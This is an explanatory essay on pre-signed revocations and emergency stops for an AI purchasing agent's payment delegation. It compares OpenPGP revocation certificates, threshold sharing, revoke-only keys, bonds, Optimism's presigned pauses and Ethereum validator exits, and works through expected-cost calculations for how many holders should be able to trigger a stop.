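Under Schrock's rules, a revocation with a future date has no effect until that date. The provider would refuse the message on 15 June and keep refusing it for 16 days, while the agent went on making payments. A future date does prevent a thief who steals the file early from using it. It could also mark a planned end to the agent's work, though an expiry date on the delegation would do that more simply. For an emergency stop, the director should never choose a future date.

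A January date stops the agent promptly but makes the record misleading. An auditor might later ask whether the delegation was in force for a payment made on 1 March, and would run the nine checks with that date as the decision time. All nine would pass because the revocation gives 12 January as its effective date, so the auditor would conclude that the agent had no authority. The same would happen for every payment from January to June, although the company had approved all of them.

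OpenPGP programs avoid the delay by ignoring the date on a hard revocation. Under the rule in Gallagher and Gillmor's draft, they treat hard revocations "as if their creation date was in the infinite past", even if the date is still to come. Gillmor and Gallagher also point out that a later signature that its maker marked as non-revocable cannot prevent an older escrowed revocation from taking effect. An attacker with the key therefore cannot block the stop by signing something newer.

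This disrupts legitimate past work. A supplier who received a signed order in March and checked it again before shipping in late June would find that the signature was no longer valid. Captured payments would not reverse automatically, but unfinished transactions could stall. The supplier would be right to hold the order if an attacker had been using the key since March, but if the agent had only malfunctioned on 14 June, the company would have to confirm several months of valid orders by hand.

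A soft revocation would preserve old orders only if its date were close to the day of the stop. Gillmor and Gallagher suggest replacing an escrowed soft revocation regularly, for example after each signature. That might suit someone who signs a few documents a week, but the purchasing agent and its sub-agents make a payment every 10 seconds. If each payment needed a signature, the company would have to replace the revocation 8,640 times a day.

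The best choice for the purchasing agent is probably to use the signing date and determine from separate records whether earlier payments are valid. The provider can log when it received the revocation, and the engineer can publish a signed note giving the actual time of the stop. An auditor would then use those records to decide which payments came before the stop. Because the note is a separate document, an error in it would not invalidate the revocation.

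Schrock has worked out rules of this sort for one specialised target, a record that a provider has committed to a particular action. The provider must make that commitment and check for revocation in one indivisible step. If the revocation comes first, the provider refuses the action. If the commitment comes first, the provider records the revocation as late. A late revocation blocks future use of the authority but doesn't change the history of the action.

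Sometimes a provider cannot tell whether a revocation or a payment came first, for example because it keeps them in separate databases. It must then refuse the action or report the outcome as indeterminate. It must not retry the payment or guess the order from clock times alone. Schrock's team has built only parts of this. A provider could reasonably apply the same rules to delegations, though the draft does not require it to.

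### Covering later delegations and sub-agents

In April the company replaces dlg-4471 with a new delegation, dlg-5020. The January revocation does not match dlg-5020, so publishing that revocation in June would not stop the agent. The director should have signed a second revocation in April and given it to the trigger holder before the new delegation took effect.

The sub-agents have the same problem, since each has its own delegation. When a relying party searches a collection of revocations, it ignores any for other targets, even if their signatures are valid. Revoking the main agent's delegation therefore stops the sub-agents only if the provider also checks the grant their authority came from. Without that check, the company needs three revocations on the first day, one for each delegation. If it renewed all three delegations daily, it would need 1,095 revocations a year, and nobody would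 notice a forgotten one until somebody tried to use it.

The company could avoid this by copying OpenPGP. Each OpenPGP certificate has a primary key, with other keys and the owner's identities attached to it, and revoking the primary key revokes them all. Similarly, the director would sign one root delegation for the purchasing agent in January. Every later delegation, including those for sub-agents, would refer to the root, and the provider would accept a payment only while the root was still valid. One pre-signed revocation of the root would then revoke every delegation.

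A root makes missed stops less likely, but it also makes false stops more damaging. One leaked file would permanently halt all three agents, and the company would have to create a new root and reissue everything beneath it. The company should use a separate root for each agent and its sub-agents, so that it can stop the purchasing agent without also stopping the one that answers customers' e-mails.

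The provider also has to verify that each delegation comes from the root it names. Gallagher and Gillmor deal with a related danger in OpenPGP, where a key owner can produce a valid revocation that names a stranger's subkey. Programs must apply such a revocation only within the signer's own certificate, because otherwise anyone could stop a stranger from receiving encrypted mail.

Revoking a root does not help if an attacker has stolen the finance director's signing key, because the attacker can use it to sign a new root. The company would need to revoke the key itself, as OpenPGP users do, but Schrock's three standard target types do not include keys. A relying party can accept other types if it has listed them in advance, but it must not accept a new type merely because it appears in a message. The company would therefore have to arrange for each provider to accept key revocations before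 the theft.

### What a valid signature cannot establish

A revocation that passes all nine checks proves that someone with the director's key revoked this delegation, but not that any other relying party has received the message. An attacker can also remove a revocation on its way to a relying party, and signing cannot prevent this.

The provider would make a worse mistake by inferring that a delegation is still good because it has found no revocation. A failed search shows only that the provider holds no valid match. With pre-signing, a valid revocation exists from the first day, but the provider is not supposed to have it until someone publishes it.

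Unlike a revocation, evidence that a delegation is still in force goes out of date. To check, a provider needs a separate signed status report and has to decide how old a report it will accept. Schrock suggests that a future format for these reports could build on Token Status List, another Internet-Draft, and forbids relying parties from treating a missing or outdated report as proof that no revocation exists. If the status service goes down, the provider has to choose between refusing payments that may be legitimate and making payments that the company may already have tried to stop.

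## Deciding who may trigger the stop

The finance director has signed a revocation of the purchasing agent's root delegation and now must decide who should hold it. If the director keeps the only copy, the company still depends on one person being awake to use it. Each extra holder of the complete file makes a missed stop less likely but a false stop more likely. Other policies need no secret file and accept a stop from anyone who meets a condition, such as possessing the agent's credential or putting up money.

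| Who can trigger | Likely cause of a missed stop | Likely cause of a false stop |
|---|---|---|
| One holder of the complete file | Nobody can reach the holder | The holder's copy leaks |
| Any of several holders with copies | Nobody can reach any of them | Any copy leaks |
| A set number of holders acting together | Too few of them answer | Enough of their shares leak |
| A delegate with a revoke-only key | A thief cancels the delegate's power | The delegate's key leaks |
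| Anyone who possesses the credential | The agent misbehaves but its credential has not leaked | Somebody finds a stray copy of the credential |
| Anyone who posts a bond | Nobody wants to pay | An attacker thinks the stop is worth the price |

### One holder, or several with copies

The simplest policy is to give the complete revocation to one person who does not own the key. Arch Linux, a volunteer-maintained operating system, does this for the main keys behind its software signatures. In *New main key holder (replace Giancarlo)*, Löthberg (2022) told colleagues that another volunteer had agreed to hold the revocation certificate for a new main key. One of those colleagues had asked Löthberg to find someone to hold the certificate before creating the key.

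This separation is easy to lose. Arch Hurd's *Master Signing Keys* repeats the policy that one developer holds each key and a different developer holds its revocation certificate, but it lists the same person in both roles for its only key. If that person kept the key and the certificate on one laptop and lost it, nobody could revoke the key.

If several people hold copies of the file, one person's absence doesn't prevent the stop. The owner could instead lock the file away to prevent early publication, but Gillmor and Gallagher point out that the owner would then have to be able to consent when the revocation was needed. That arrangement fails if the finance director is missing, so the holders need their copies beforehand.

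The company also can't take back copies of a pre-signed revocation. An employee who leaves with one can halt the agent for as long as the root delegation lasts, and the only sure remedy is to replace the root.

### A delegate who can only revoke

The director can appoint a delegate with a separate key instead of handing out a signed file. The company tells the payment provider in advance that this key may only revoke the agent's authority. The delegate signs the revocation on the day of the stop, so it states the actual date and reason. The delegate could be a person or, as Gillmor and Gallagher suggest, a machine secured differently from the one that holds the main key.

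OpenPGP has long had a feature of this kind, now deprecated, which let one key name another as its "revocation key". Gillmor and Gallagher show how a thief could defeat it:

1. Alice's key signs a statement that Bob's key may revoke it.
2. A thief steals Alice's key and signs a new set of preferences that does not mention Bob.
3. Bob learns of the theft and signs a revocation of Alice's key.

Under the current OpenPGP standard, programs must use the latest valid statement about a key that was signed with that key, and ignore the earlier ones. A program that applied this rule here would ignore Bob's appointment and therefore his revocation. The thief could also revoke the appointment, or name an accomplice in Bob's place. Alice appointed Bob in case somebody stole her key, so the appointment is useless if the stolen key can be used to cancel it.

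Gillmor and Gallagher's 2025 draft proposed a new type of signature, the delegated revoker, that no later signature can replace or revoke. An owner can appoint several delegates, and each can act alone. The appointment includes the delegate's full public key, because the old feature gave only a fingerprint and left programs to find the key. Programs may accept the delegate's key only for revoking the owner's whole certificate.

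But the owner cannot dismiss a delegate either. If Bob becomes hostile or loses his key, Alice has to abandon her own key and start again. If the appointment is public, attackers also know whom to target. The draft suggests creating a new key for the purpose and sending it encrypted to the delegate, so that the appointment does not reveal who holds it.

No current specification contains this design. The expired 2025 draft had headings on sharing either kind of revocation power among a group, but only placeholder notes under them. The newer draft by Gallagher and Gillmor leaves out delegated revokers.

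The argument about the thief still applies to agents. A payment provider using Schrock's format could store a delegate's revoke-only key next to the finance director's key. It should not remove the delegate's key just because a request is signed with the director's. A reasonable compromise would be to notify the delegate and wait a week before removing the key. The company could then dismiss a bad delegate, but a thief who had the director's key would have to go unnoticed for a week to remove the delegate's.

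### Every key the agent has ever had

ATP, a proposed protocol that records agents' identities on the Bitcoin blockchain, spreads the power to revoke much more widely. An agent replaces its keys by publishing a new identity linked to the previous one, forming a chain. Under ATP Core Contributors' *AIP-03* (2026), any key in the chain, past or present, can permanently destroy the whole identity unless its key set has expired. The owner must then start over with a new identity.

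ATP Core Contributors' *AIP-02* (2026) requires a signature from the current set of keys and one from the new set to replace the keys, and only the first valid replacement counts. A thief with a retired key therefore cannot take over the agent's identity or act as the agent, but can still destroy the identity. A thief with a current key can take control of the identity by replacing the keys before the owner does. The owner can then use an old key to destroy the identity, but cannot recover it.

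This is a sensible division of power for an emergency stop, but it fits awkwardly with key rotation, the practice of replacing keys regularly. Rotation is supposed to limit the damage from a stolen key, but here each rotation increases the number of keys that can kill the agent. In the AIP-03 draft's example, a chain of three identities with two keys each has six such keys. The table below extends the example, assuming that each rotation introduces two new keys and that each key has an independent 2% chance of leaking in a year.

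| History of the identity | Keys that can destroy it | Chance that at least one leaks in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Never rotated | 2 | 4% |
| Rotated twice | 6 | 11% |
| Rotated quarterly for three years | 26 | 41% |
| Rotated quarterly, with keys expiring after a year | 8 | 15% |

The last row uses the remedy in ATP Core Contributors' *AIP-04* (2026), which removes the power to revoke from expired keys and suggests key lifespans such as one year. But an identity whose current keys have expired cannot move to new ones, so a company that forgets to replace its keys before they expire loses the identity permanently.

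The drafts offer little else against a leaked old key. ATP Core Contributors advise an owner who suspects that someone may crack a retired key to destroy the identity first, using the current key. The owner can then choose when the stop happens but cannot avoid it. The draft estimates that publishing a revocation costs $1 to $3, so the attack is cheap for anyone who has the key.

The drafts also conflict on whether old keys can revoke an identity. Under one passage of AIP-02, a replaced identity can issue "no second supersession, no revocation, nothing", but elsewhere the draft, like AIP-03, still lets old keys revoke. Suppose a thief has hijacked the purchasing agent's identity and the finance director tries to revoke it with an old key. A payment provider that follows the first passage would ignore the revocation, while one that follows AIP-03 would stop the agent. Owners can't depend on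 this protection until the drafts are consistent.

A revocation with a future start time is weaker still. ATP Core Contributors specify that replacing the keys before that time cancels the revocation, so a thief with a current key could replace the keys and cancel it.

### Anyone who possesses the credential

Websites prove their identity to browsers with certificates, which many obtain automatically through a standard called ACME (RFC 8555). Let's Encrypt, a large certificate issuer, explains who may revoke its certificates in *Revoking Certificates*, last updated in July 2025. It accepts a request from the account that obtained the certificate, from any account that proves control of all the domain names in it, or from anyone who signs the request with the certificate's private key.

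The last of these lets a stranger who finds a private key on a public website revoke every certificate that uses it. Anyone who has the key could already impersonate the sites those certificates belong to, so a stranger's ability to sign with it is good evidence that the certificates need revoking.

Proof of domain control helps an owner who has lost every key. In June 2020, Matt Palmer asked the group responsible for the ACME protocol to consider revocation requests that would not need immediate access to the private key, with OpenPGP's revocation certificates as one model. Pinter (2020), in *Revocation via ACME using pre-signed artifact*, replied that ACME already covered lost keys, because the owner can open a new account, prove control of the domains and use that account to revoke the certificate. A payment provider could offer the purchasing agent's company a similar route, but the two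 would have to agree beforehand on what counts as proof.

Pinter's answer does not help third parties who find leaked keys. Palmer (2024) explains that Pwnedkeys, a service that records such keys, publishes a statement signed by each key as evidence of the leak. To revoke certificates through ACME, Pwnedkeys would have to keep the private keys online in a central database, which would be an attractive target for attackers. With a pre-signed revocation, the finder could sign once and delete the key, but Let's Encrypt's page lists no such option.

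Giving a trusted person the ACME account key is a poor substitute for a pre-signed revocation. A contributor to the Let's Encrypt forum thread *Equivalent to PGP revocation certificates?* points out that whoever holds the key can also obtain new certificates and change the account's contact details.

GitHub, which hosts software code, applies the same principle to access tokens. GitHub's *Revocation* documents an interface through which anyone can submit tokens they have found for revocation. GitHub rejects requests from callers who are logged in. Each request can contain up to 1,000 tokens, and GitHub allows up to 60 requests an hour. GitHub notifies the owners and cannot reactivate the tokens once they are revoked. The interface accepts two kinds of personal access token, tokens issued to outside applications, and the access and refresh tokens that GitHub Apps use on behalf of a user.

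If the purchasing company had a coding agent and somebody pasted the agent's token into a public log, anyone who saw it could cut off the agent's access with one request. The agent would stop without warning, but the company would have to replace the exposed token anyway.

The policy doesn't help when an agent misbehaves but its credential has not leaked. A supplier who notices that the purchasing agent has ordered 4,000 chairs has no token to submit. An engineer could copy the token from the agent's machine, but may not have access to the machine in an emergency. GitHub's *Credential revocation and deauthorization by token type* describes a separate feature for such cases, which lets administrators revoke all credentials of one type across an organisation, but this also requires an authorised person to be available.

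### Anyone who puts up money

A bond lets strangers trigger a stop but makes them pay for it. The best-known example comes from MakerDAO, now called Sky, which runs a lending system on the Ethereum blockchain. Holders of its voting token, MKR, could shut down the whole system by depositing tokens in a program called the Emergency Shutdown Module. According to Sky's *Emergency Shutdown*, anyone could start the shutdown once total deposits reached a threshold. An unofficial copy of the MakerDAO manual, also titled *Emergency Shutdown*, lists a past threshold of 50,000 MKR.

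Depositors lost their tokens permanently, even if the total never reached the threshold. The remaining holders could vote to compensate them but did not have to. This cost deterred pranksters, but honest holders also had to pay it when they acted for everyone else's benefit.

A second problem was that deposits were public. Sky's documentation warns holders who can't reach the threshold alone against depositing tokens in the hope that others will follow, because the voters who governed the system could see the deposit and disarm the module first. It recommends that holders coordinate beforehand, preferably with software that hides how much they have committed. The module was meant partly to stop malicious governance, yet governance could switch it off, which is the same weakness as in OpenPGP's old revocation keys.

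The module no longer works. In May 2025, Sky (2025) proposed changes that moved voting from MKR to a new token and disabled the module by setting its threshold to infinity. ChainSecurity's *Code Assessment of the Chief Migration Smart Contracts* (2025), an audit of the new code, confirms that burning MKR can no longer trigger a shutdown. The audit did not examine the economic consequences of removing this trigger. Sky's documentation now marks the module as deprecated.

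The same package registered a program called Protego, which lets voters cancel planned changes during a waiting period (48 hours at the time). According to ChainSecurity, Sky also has pre-written emergency actions that skip the waiting period. These controls depend on governance acting properly, so they do not replace a stop that a minority could pay to use against governance.

A bond for stopping the purchasing agent would have to be large enough to deter a competitor who would profit from a stop. If a false stop costs the company $20,000, a bond of that size, forfeited to the company, would cover the loss. Few on-call engineers would risk $20,000 of their own money to do their job. The company could promise a refund after a justified stop, but someone would have to judge whether the stop was justified, and a supplier may not trust the company to judge fairly. Bonds make more sense for outsiders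 than for staff who already have a duty to act.

### Requiring several holders to agree

A company can also split the power to stop the agent among several people, so that no one can use it alone. The Tails project, which develops a privacy-focused operating system, designed such a scheme for revoking the key that signs its releases. The scheme uses Shamir's secret sharing, a standard mathematical method, to divide the revocation certificate into shares. Any three different shares are enough to rebuild the certificate, while two reveal nothing about it.

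Tails gave each member of its board a different share. It also defined three groups of trusted outsiders and gave everyone in a group an identical copy of that group's share. Three board members could therefore revoke the key, as could one person from each of the outside groups. The copies protected against absences, but the members of one outside group could not revoke the key by themselves, because they had only one share between them.

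The design document is marked obsolete, but Tails' page about its keys still describes the certificate as split among different people. In Tails' *Act on the reviews of our revocation certificate mechanism*, reviewers suggested splitting a revoke-only key instead, because it can have an expiry date.

Splitting the file would suit the purchasing agent because the rebuilt file is an ordinary revocation signed by the finance director, so the payment provider would need no new software. The holder who rebuilds the file could fail to publish it, so the holders should send their shares to more than one person.

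The alternative is to give each holder a separate key and require several signatures. ENS DAO, an organisation of token holders that governs a naming service on Ethereum, has an eight-member security council whose only power is to cancel malicious proposals before they take effect. Any four members can do this. *Renewal of the Security Council*, an ENS DAO proposal that passed in 2026, replaced an inactive member because the council cannot act unless enough members respond. It also kept a rule that no four members may share a legal jurisdiction, so that no single country can force the council to act.

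The council's power lasts two years, and only a vote of the whole organisation can extend it. The term limit means that a hostile council that nobody can dismiss will still lose its power eventually, though possibly too late to prevent harm.

### How many of five holders

The best threshold depends on how often holders are unreachable, how often their shares leak, and how much harm each kind of failure would do. Suppose the company chooses five holders. Each has a 20% chance of being unreachable in an emergency and a 2% chance per year of leaking a share to someone who would use it. Assume for now that these failures are independent.

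If stopping the agent takes any two of the five, the company misses a stop when it reaches nobody or only one person. The chance of reaching nobody is 0.2⁵, or 0.032%, and the chance of reaching exactly one is 5 × 0.8 × 0.2⁴, or 0.64%, for a total of 0.67%. A false stop needs at least two leaks in the same year. The chance of no leaks is 0.98⁵, or 90.39%, and the chance of exactly one is 5 × 0.02 × 0.98⁴, or 9.22%, which leaves a 0.38% chance of two or more.

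Now suppose that a false stop costs $20,000 and a missed stop costs $1 million, roughly what the purchasing agent and its sub-agents could spend in 14 hours. If there is one emergency every ten years, the yearly cost is:

0.1 × (chance of a missed stop) × $1,000,000 + (yearly chance of a false stop) × $20,000

| Policy | Missed stops, per emergency | False stops, per year | Expected yearly cost |
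|---|---|---|---|
| One holder | 20% | 2% | $20,400 |
| Any one of five | 0.03% | 9.6% | $1,950 |
| Any two of five | 0.67% | 0.38% | $750 |
| Any three of five | 5.8% | 0.008% | $5,790 |

Most of the reduction in expected loss comes from having more than one holder. Giving complete copies to five people instead of one cuts the expected loss by more than 90%, even though false stops become almost five times as likely. Requiring two of the five to agree reduces it further. Requiring three almost eliminates false stops but makes missed stops nearly nine times as likely as with two, which is a bad tradeoff when a missed stop causes 50 times as much loss as a false one.

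Requiring two holders to agree is a fairly robust choice. If the other figures stay the same, it is the cheapest of the three shared policies when a missed stop costs between about $15,000 and $2.9 million. Above that range, the company should let any one holder act. Below it, a missed stop costs less than a false one, and the company should require three holders to agree.

The calculation leaves out two practical problems, delay and the buildup of leaked shares. Holders who have to agree must first reach each other, and every ten minutes this takes can cost the company another $12,000 in payments. If the company never replaces the shares, the chance that at least two of the five have leaked reaches 3.1% after three years, well above three times the yearly figure.

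### When the holders fail together

The five holders probably won't fail independently. They may work in the same office, use the same chat system or keep their shares in the same password manager. The table shows the expected yearly cost under different assumptions about shared failures, with the other figures unchanged.

| Assumption | Any one of five | Any two of five | Any three of five |
|---|---|---|---|
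| All failures are independent | $1,950 | $750 | $5,790 |
| In one emergency out of 20, something cuts off all five | $6,950 | $5,720 | $10,500 |
| The five shares leak together or not at all | $430 | $1,070 | $6,190 |
| The five holders are reachable together or not at all | $21,920 | $20,080 | $20,000 |

If a shared outage occurs in one emergency out of 20, losses under the two-holder policy become more than seven times as large. This increase is much larger than the difference between requiring one holder and requiring two under the original assumptions.

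In the third row, all five holders keep their shares in one password manager, and the only danger is a 2% yearly chance that an attacker breaks into it and gets every share. A threshold doesn't prevent false stops here, because the attacker always has enough shares, but it still causes missed stops, so the cheapest policy is to let any holder act alone. In the last row, the holders are always unreachable at the same time, so five are no easier to reach than one. Three-of-five is slightly cheaper than the other policies because it has the fewest false stops, but it still costs the company nearly as much as having a single holder.

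Emergencies make it more likely that several holders will be unreachable at once. An attacker who has hijacked the purchasing agent may also have locked staff out of the company's e-mail and chat. A holder who answers four out of five test calls on ordinary days may therefore be much harder to reach in an emergency. Tails planned for this by asking someone in an outside group to host the holders' mailing list on a different server from its usual communications.

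The company can do something similar by choosing some holders from outside the company. If all five are employees and an attack cuts off everyone inside, nobody can trigger the stop, whatever the threshold. With two employees and three people from other organisations, such as a monitoring firm and a law firm, the company can still reach two of the three outsiders 90% of the time.

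## Storing the revocation and keeping it valid

The five holders may keep their shares for years before they need them. The systems that check the signed file change in that time, so a revocation that passed every test in January 2027 may fail in 2028, even though the file is the same.

| What changes | Why the stored revocation fails |
|---|---|
| The company replaces the root delegation | The identifier and digest in the message no longer match |
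| The payment provider removes a former finance director's key | The provider has no key that can verify the signature |
| The provider adopts a new version of the message format | The message states the old version, and nobody can edit it without breaking the signature |
| A system that numbers its instructions moves past the number in the message | The system accepts only the next number |

Schrock's format has no sequence numbers, but shared wallets on Ethereum do.

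Each day that a stale file leaves the company without a working revocation adds about $274 to its expected losses, assuming one emergency every ten years and a loss of $1 million for each missed stop, as in the comparison of holders. Three such days cost more than the $750 for a whole year under the two-of-five policy. If the file is stale all year and nobody notices, the expected loss is $100,000, about five times that of relying on a single holder.

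The best evidence on upkeep comes from Ethereum, where two groups relied on pre-signed stops and both later got an alternative that needs less upkeep.

### Optimism's pre-signed pauses

Optimism develops software for running blockchains on top of Ethereum. A group of these chains, called the Superchain, shares an emergency control for pausing withdrawals to Ethereum in case a bug lets an attacker take other people's money. Deposits and activity on the chains continue. *Improving Superchain Incident Response Capabilities*, from OP Labs, the company that develops much of the chains' code, explains that the control was designed to pause every participating chain together because they run the same code. A flaw in one therefore probably exists in the others.

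The Optimism Foundation could trigger the pause, but only from a shared wallet that needed several people's signatures. To avoid collecting them during an attack, the signers approved the pause in advance. *Superchain Presigned Pause*, the project's instructions for them, sets out the procedure:

1. A facilitator prepares several draft transactions, each with a different nonce, the sequence number of a transaction from the wallet.
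2. Each signer opens a simulation of the draft. The signer checks the network, the time and the sender, then confirms that the transaction would switch the pause on and change nothing else of significance.
3. The signer compares two fingerprints in the simulation with those on the screen of a hardware wallet, a small device that holds the signing key. If they match, the signer approves.
4. The facilitator merges everyone's signatures into one file per nonce, verifies them, simulates the result and stores it.

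None of this puts anything on the blockchain. Once a file has enough signatures, anyone who holds it can execute the pause.

The simulation in step 4 uses the signatures, so it is riskier than the one in step 2, which needs none. The instructions warn facilitators not to run it in a public project on Tenderly, the simulation service, because anyone who can see the simulation can extract the signatures and pause withdrawals.

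The sequence numbers created most of the upkeep. The wallet uses its numbers in order, so each ordinary transaction made one of the stored files useless, and the signers had to sign a batch in advance. But the numbers also let the foundation disable a leaked file by using its number for another transaction. The purchasing company cannot do this with a revocation in Schrock's format, which remains usable for as long as the root delegation exists.

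An undated runbook from OP Labs describes how the files were stored. The foundation had authorised both OP Labs and Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, to hold them. OP Labs kept its copies in Google Cloud's secret storage service, and its on-call security engineer could execute one alone. The engineer logged in with a physical security key, connected to a private network and sent a command to a small program that retrieved and submitted the file. *op-defender* (2024), the program's public page, lists faster incident response as the program's purpose. Requiring several signers protected the foundation while the files were being made, but afterward one engineer, or a thief with the same access, could submit them.

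### Two vaults during upgrades

Some upgrades to Optimism's contracts, the programs that run on the blockchain, invalidated every stored file. If the signers had waited until after an upgrade to replace the files, the foundation would have had no quick way to pause in the meantime, when the new code was most likely to contain an undiscovered bug.

*Superchain Presigned Pause* avoids this gap with two vaults. Before the upgrade, the signers simulate the pause against the new contracts, sign new files and put them in a temporary vault. The main vault keeps the old files, which still work. After the upgrade, the facilitator moves the new files into the main vault, where they overwrite any old files that have the same numbers. Any other organisation that depends on the files must receive the new ones before the upgrade.

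### Replacing the files with a key

The procedure worked in theory but was laborious. In its *Proposal Preview*, OP Labs proposed replacing the files with a private key whose only power was to authorise the pause. The foundation would no longer have to re-sign a batch of transactions around certain upgrades. It would replace the key about every three months and could share it with outside organisations such as OP Labs.

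OP Labs argued that this "does not change the existing security model", because in either case the foundation holds secret material that can trigger the pause quickly. That is fair if a thief triggers only one pause. But someone who steals the key can sign new pauses until it is replaced, whereas a stolen batch of files allowed at most one pause per file, and only until the wallet moved past their numbers. Replacing the key is easier, though, because it takes one transaction instead of another signing ceremony.

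In *Upgrade Proposal #13*, Maurelian, Lewej and Kelvin put the change to a vote along with several others and planned the upgrade for 7 April 2025. The Optimism Foundation's voting page, *Upgrade Proposal #13* (2025), records 57.9 million votes for and about 250,000 against, and marks the proposal as executed on 22 March. The page lists no substantive blockchain transactions, so that date is the end of the vote, not the upgrade itself. Optimism's *Stage 1 Roles and Requirements* now includes the pause key as an optional part of its standard design. Optimism also announced a drill of its improved incident response on a test network.

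The current design places the key under Optimism's Security Council instead of the foundation. Optimism's *DeputyPauseModule*, which is still marked "Proposed", describes a system in which the key's holder signs a message and anyone may submit it. A thief who also has the key could empty the account that pays the holder's transaction fees, but could not stop somebody else from submitting the message. Each message has a single-use number, and the numbers need not be sequential, so the wallet's other activity does not use them up. The contract accepts a new key only after that key has signed a test message. Optimism also recommends keeping duplicates in several secure places and requires that a pause be possible within 30 minutes of the decision.

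The key cannot lift a pause, and the council can take away the key's power at any time. A pause lapses after three months, or six if somebody pauses one chain and then all of them, unless the council resets the control. A thief with the key can therefore disrupt withdrawals only temporarily.

### Exits signed for somebody else

Ethereum's validators are computers that help confirm its transactions, each backed by a deposit of ether, the network's currency. A validator has an active key, which stays online to sign its work, and a withdrawal credential, which controls the deposit and can stay offline. Many owners pay a company to run the validator, in which case the company holds the active key and the owner holds the withdrawal credential.

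Until recently, only the active key could sign an exit, the message that ends a validator's work and starts the release of the deposit. An operator that refused to sign or went out of business could leave the owner's money stuck. Consensys, an Ethereum software company, describes the usual workaround, in which the operator signs an exit in advance and gives it to the owner, who can submit it at any time. *Preparing Voluntary Exits in Advance* (Ladislaus, 2023) recommends that people who run their own validators also sign an exit in advance, so that their heirs can recover the deposit and they can act quickly if somebody steals the machine.

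With the purchasing agent, the principal signs the stop message and gives it to others. Here the operator signs it, and the owner holds it in case the operator becomes unreachable or hostile. Expiry is especially dangerous here because the owner then needs a new signature from that same operator.

The exits did expire. Each Ethereum upgrade has a four-byte version number, and an exit's signature covered the number in force on the date in the message. *EIP-7044*, a set of slides by dapplion, explains that the rules for checking exits kept only the current and previous numbers. The check therefore used the wrong number for any older exit, and the signature failed.

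| Version on the exit | During Bellatrix | During Capella, the next upgrade | During Deneb, under the old rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altair | Valid | Invalid | Invalid |
| Bellatrix | Valid | Valid | Invalid |
| Capella | Not yet in force | Valid | Valid |

Owners needed a new message at least every second upgrade, and Ladislaus suggested replacing it after every upgrade. An operator could try to sign for future upgrades by guessing their numbers, which had so far gone up by one each time. dapplion considered this brittle because no rule required the numbers to keep following that pattern.

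### Making the exits permanent

Lion (2023) proposed in *EIP-7044* that exits use Capella's version number forever. Ethereum's developers had originally limited the validity of exits because, if the network split into two lasting chains, somebody could replay an exit from one chain on the other. Lion thought this danger too small to justify the inconvenience of the limit, since a replay would not put the deposit at risk and the owner could deposit again on the chain where the exit was unwanted.

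Ethereum adopted the change in the Deneb upgrade. Capella exits stayed valid, but exits that people had already signed with Deneb's number no longer worked, even though preparing early for the next upgrade had been sensible under the old rule.

Even a permanent message depends on up-to-date software. solanaXpeter's *fix*, a proposed correction to an Ethereum program maintained by ChainSafe, describes how the program applies older rules and discards some waiting exits whose signatures are still valid. A validator's owner could submit a valid exit and have this program drop it before it reached a block.

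Permanence also creates a storage problem. In *Withdrawal Credentials Exits Based On A Generalized Message Bus*, an early discussion of the idea, one participant doubted that a staking service could safely hold exits that never expire over the long term. The idea's defender agreed, but thought it was better than nothing until a full solution arrived. If a copy has a 2% chance of leaking each year, the chance that it leaks within ten years is 18%. A forgotten copy on a discarded laptop eventually became harmless under the old rule, but under the new one it can force an exit for as long as the validator runs.

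### Letting the owner act directly

*EIP-7002* (Ryan, Kalinin and colleagues, 2023) called pre-signed exits "insufficient work-arounds" and proposed a more thorough repair, which gave the withdrawal credential the power to start an exit. An owner now sends a request to a contract on Ethereum, which passes it to the part of the network that manages validators. The operator does not have to sign anything, so the method works even if the operator has lost the active key, and the owner has no secret message to store.

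Each block can take up to 16 requests, and the rest wait in a queue. To prevent someone from filling the queue cheaply, the contract charges a fee that is negligible at first but rises exponentially when requests average more than two per block. By the proposal's formula, an attacker who added 16 requests to every block would pay more than one ether per request after about ten minutes.

The Ethereum Foundation's *EIP-7002 El Triggerable Withdrawals* lists the tests for triggerable withdrawals under the Prague upgrade. These withdrawals remove the main reason for owners to collect pre-signed exits from operators. A stored exit can still be a useful backup for someone else to submit if the owner disappears, and dapplion points out that it needs less protection than the owner's secret recovery phrase.

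### How many exits to sign, and how long they take

Lido, a service that pools deposits and pays independent operators to run validators, had to manage pre-signed exits on a large scale. Lido suggests that operators inspect the data before signing, sign exits for about 10% of their validators, and add more as the supply runs low. It also advises them to encrypt the stored messages, because a thief could submit them and exit every validator they cover.

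*Withdrawals*, Lido's original proposal, explains that each operator keeps its own messages because, if Lido held them all, a single software error could exit every operator's validators. The operators' software reports how many messages remain, and Lido separately monitors whether validators exit when asked. One commenter wanted Lido to require a minimum number of signed messages. Lido replied that it had no simple and secure way to verify that the messages existed, and would judge operators by their results.

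The 10% figure would be a mistake for AI agents. Lido uses exits mostly to meet customers' withdrawals, and it picks validators by a predictable rule, so operators know which ones to prepare. A company cannot predict which of its agents will malfunction, so it needs a working revocation for every one. It can still follow Lido's reasoning by storing the revocations separately, so that a thief who steals one set cannot stop every agent.

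A valid exit may also have to wait in a queue. Ethereum limits how many validators can leave in each epoch (6.4 minutes) to protect network security. *Adding flexibility to Ethereum's exit queue* puts the limit at 16 per epoch in April 2025, so a validator with 160 others ahead of it would wait ten epochs, or about an hour. Ladislaus estimated a wait of about 26 minutes when the queue is empty.

The length of an exit queue is hard to predict. Lido's *Exiting ~7,000 Validators* describes how A41, an operator that was closing down, withdrew 6,918 validators. The queue was almost 19 days long when Lido planned the exits in December 2025, but had fallen to less than a day by the time A41 carried them out. At the limit of about 1,800 validators a day, exiting them all would have taken nearly four days even with no other validators in the queue.

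A payment provider has no comparable reason to delay a revocation. In 19 days, the purchasing agent and its sub-agents could spend almost $33 million. The company should ask the provider whether revocations wait behind ordinary requests, because the signed file cannot control that.

### A maintenance procedure for the purchasing agent

The company can adapt these practices into four steps.

The company keeps an inventory that lists, for each agent, the root delegation, its digest, the format version, the signing key, the relying parties that accept the revocation and the people who hold shares. It also lists the changes that would make the revocation useless, so that anyone planning one knows to replace the revocation first. A revocation can lose coverage even when its file hasn't changed. *Maintenance Upgrade Proposal*, for example, transfers four chains from Optimism's ownership to a company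 called Conduit, which can then connect them to its own pause control. The purchasing company has the same problem if it moves some payments to a second provider that has never stored the finance director's key.

An engineer should run the signing-day checks before anyone splits the file into shares, because rebuilding it for each later test would create another complete copy that someone could steal. Only the signature has to stay secret, so the company can keep an unsigned copy of the other fields and have a program compare them every day with the current delegation, format version and list of accepted keys. To test the provider's own software, the director can sign a delegation and revocation for a dummy agent that has no money to spend.

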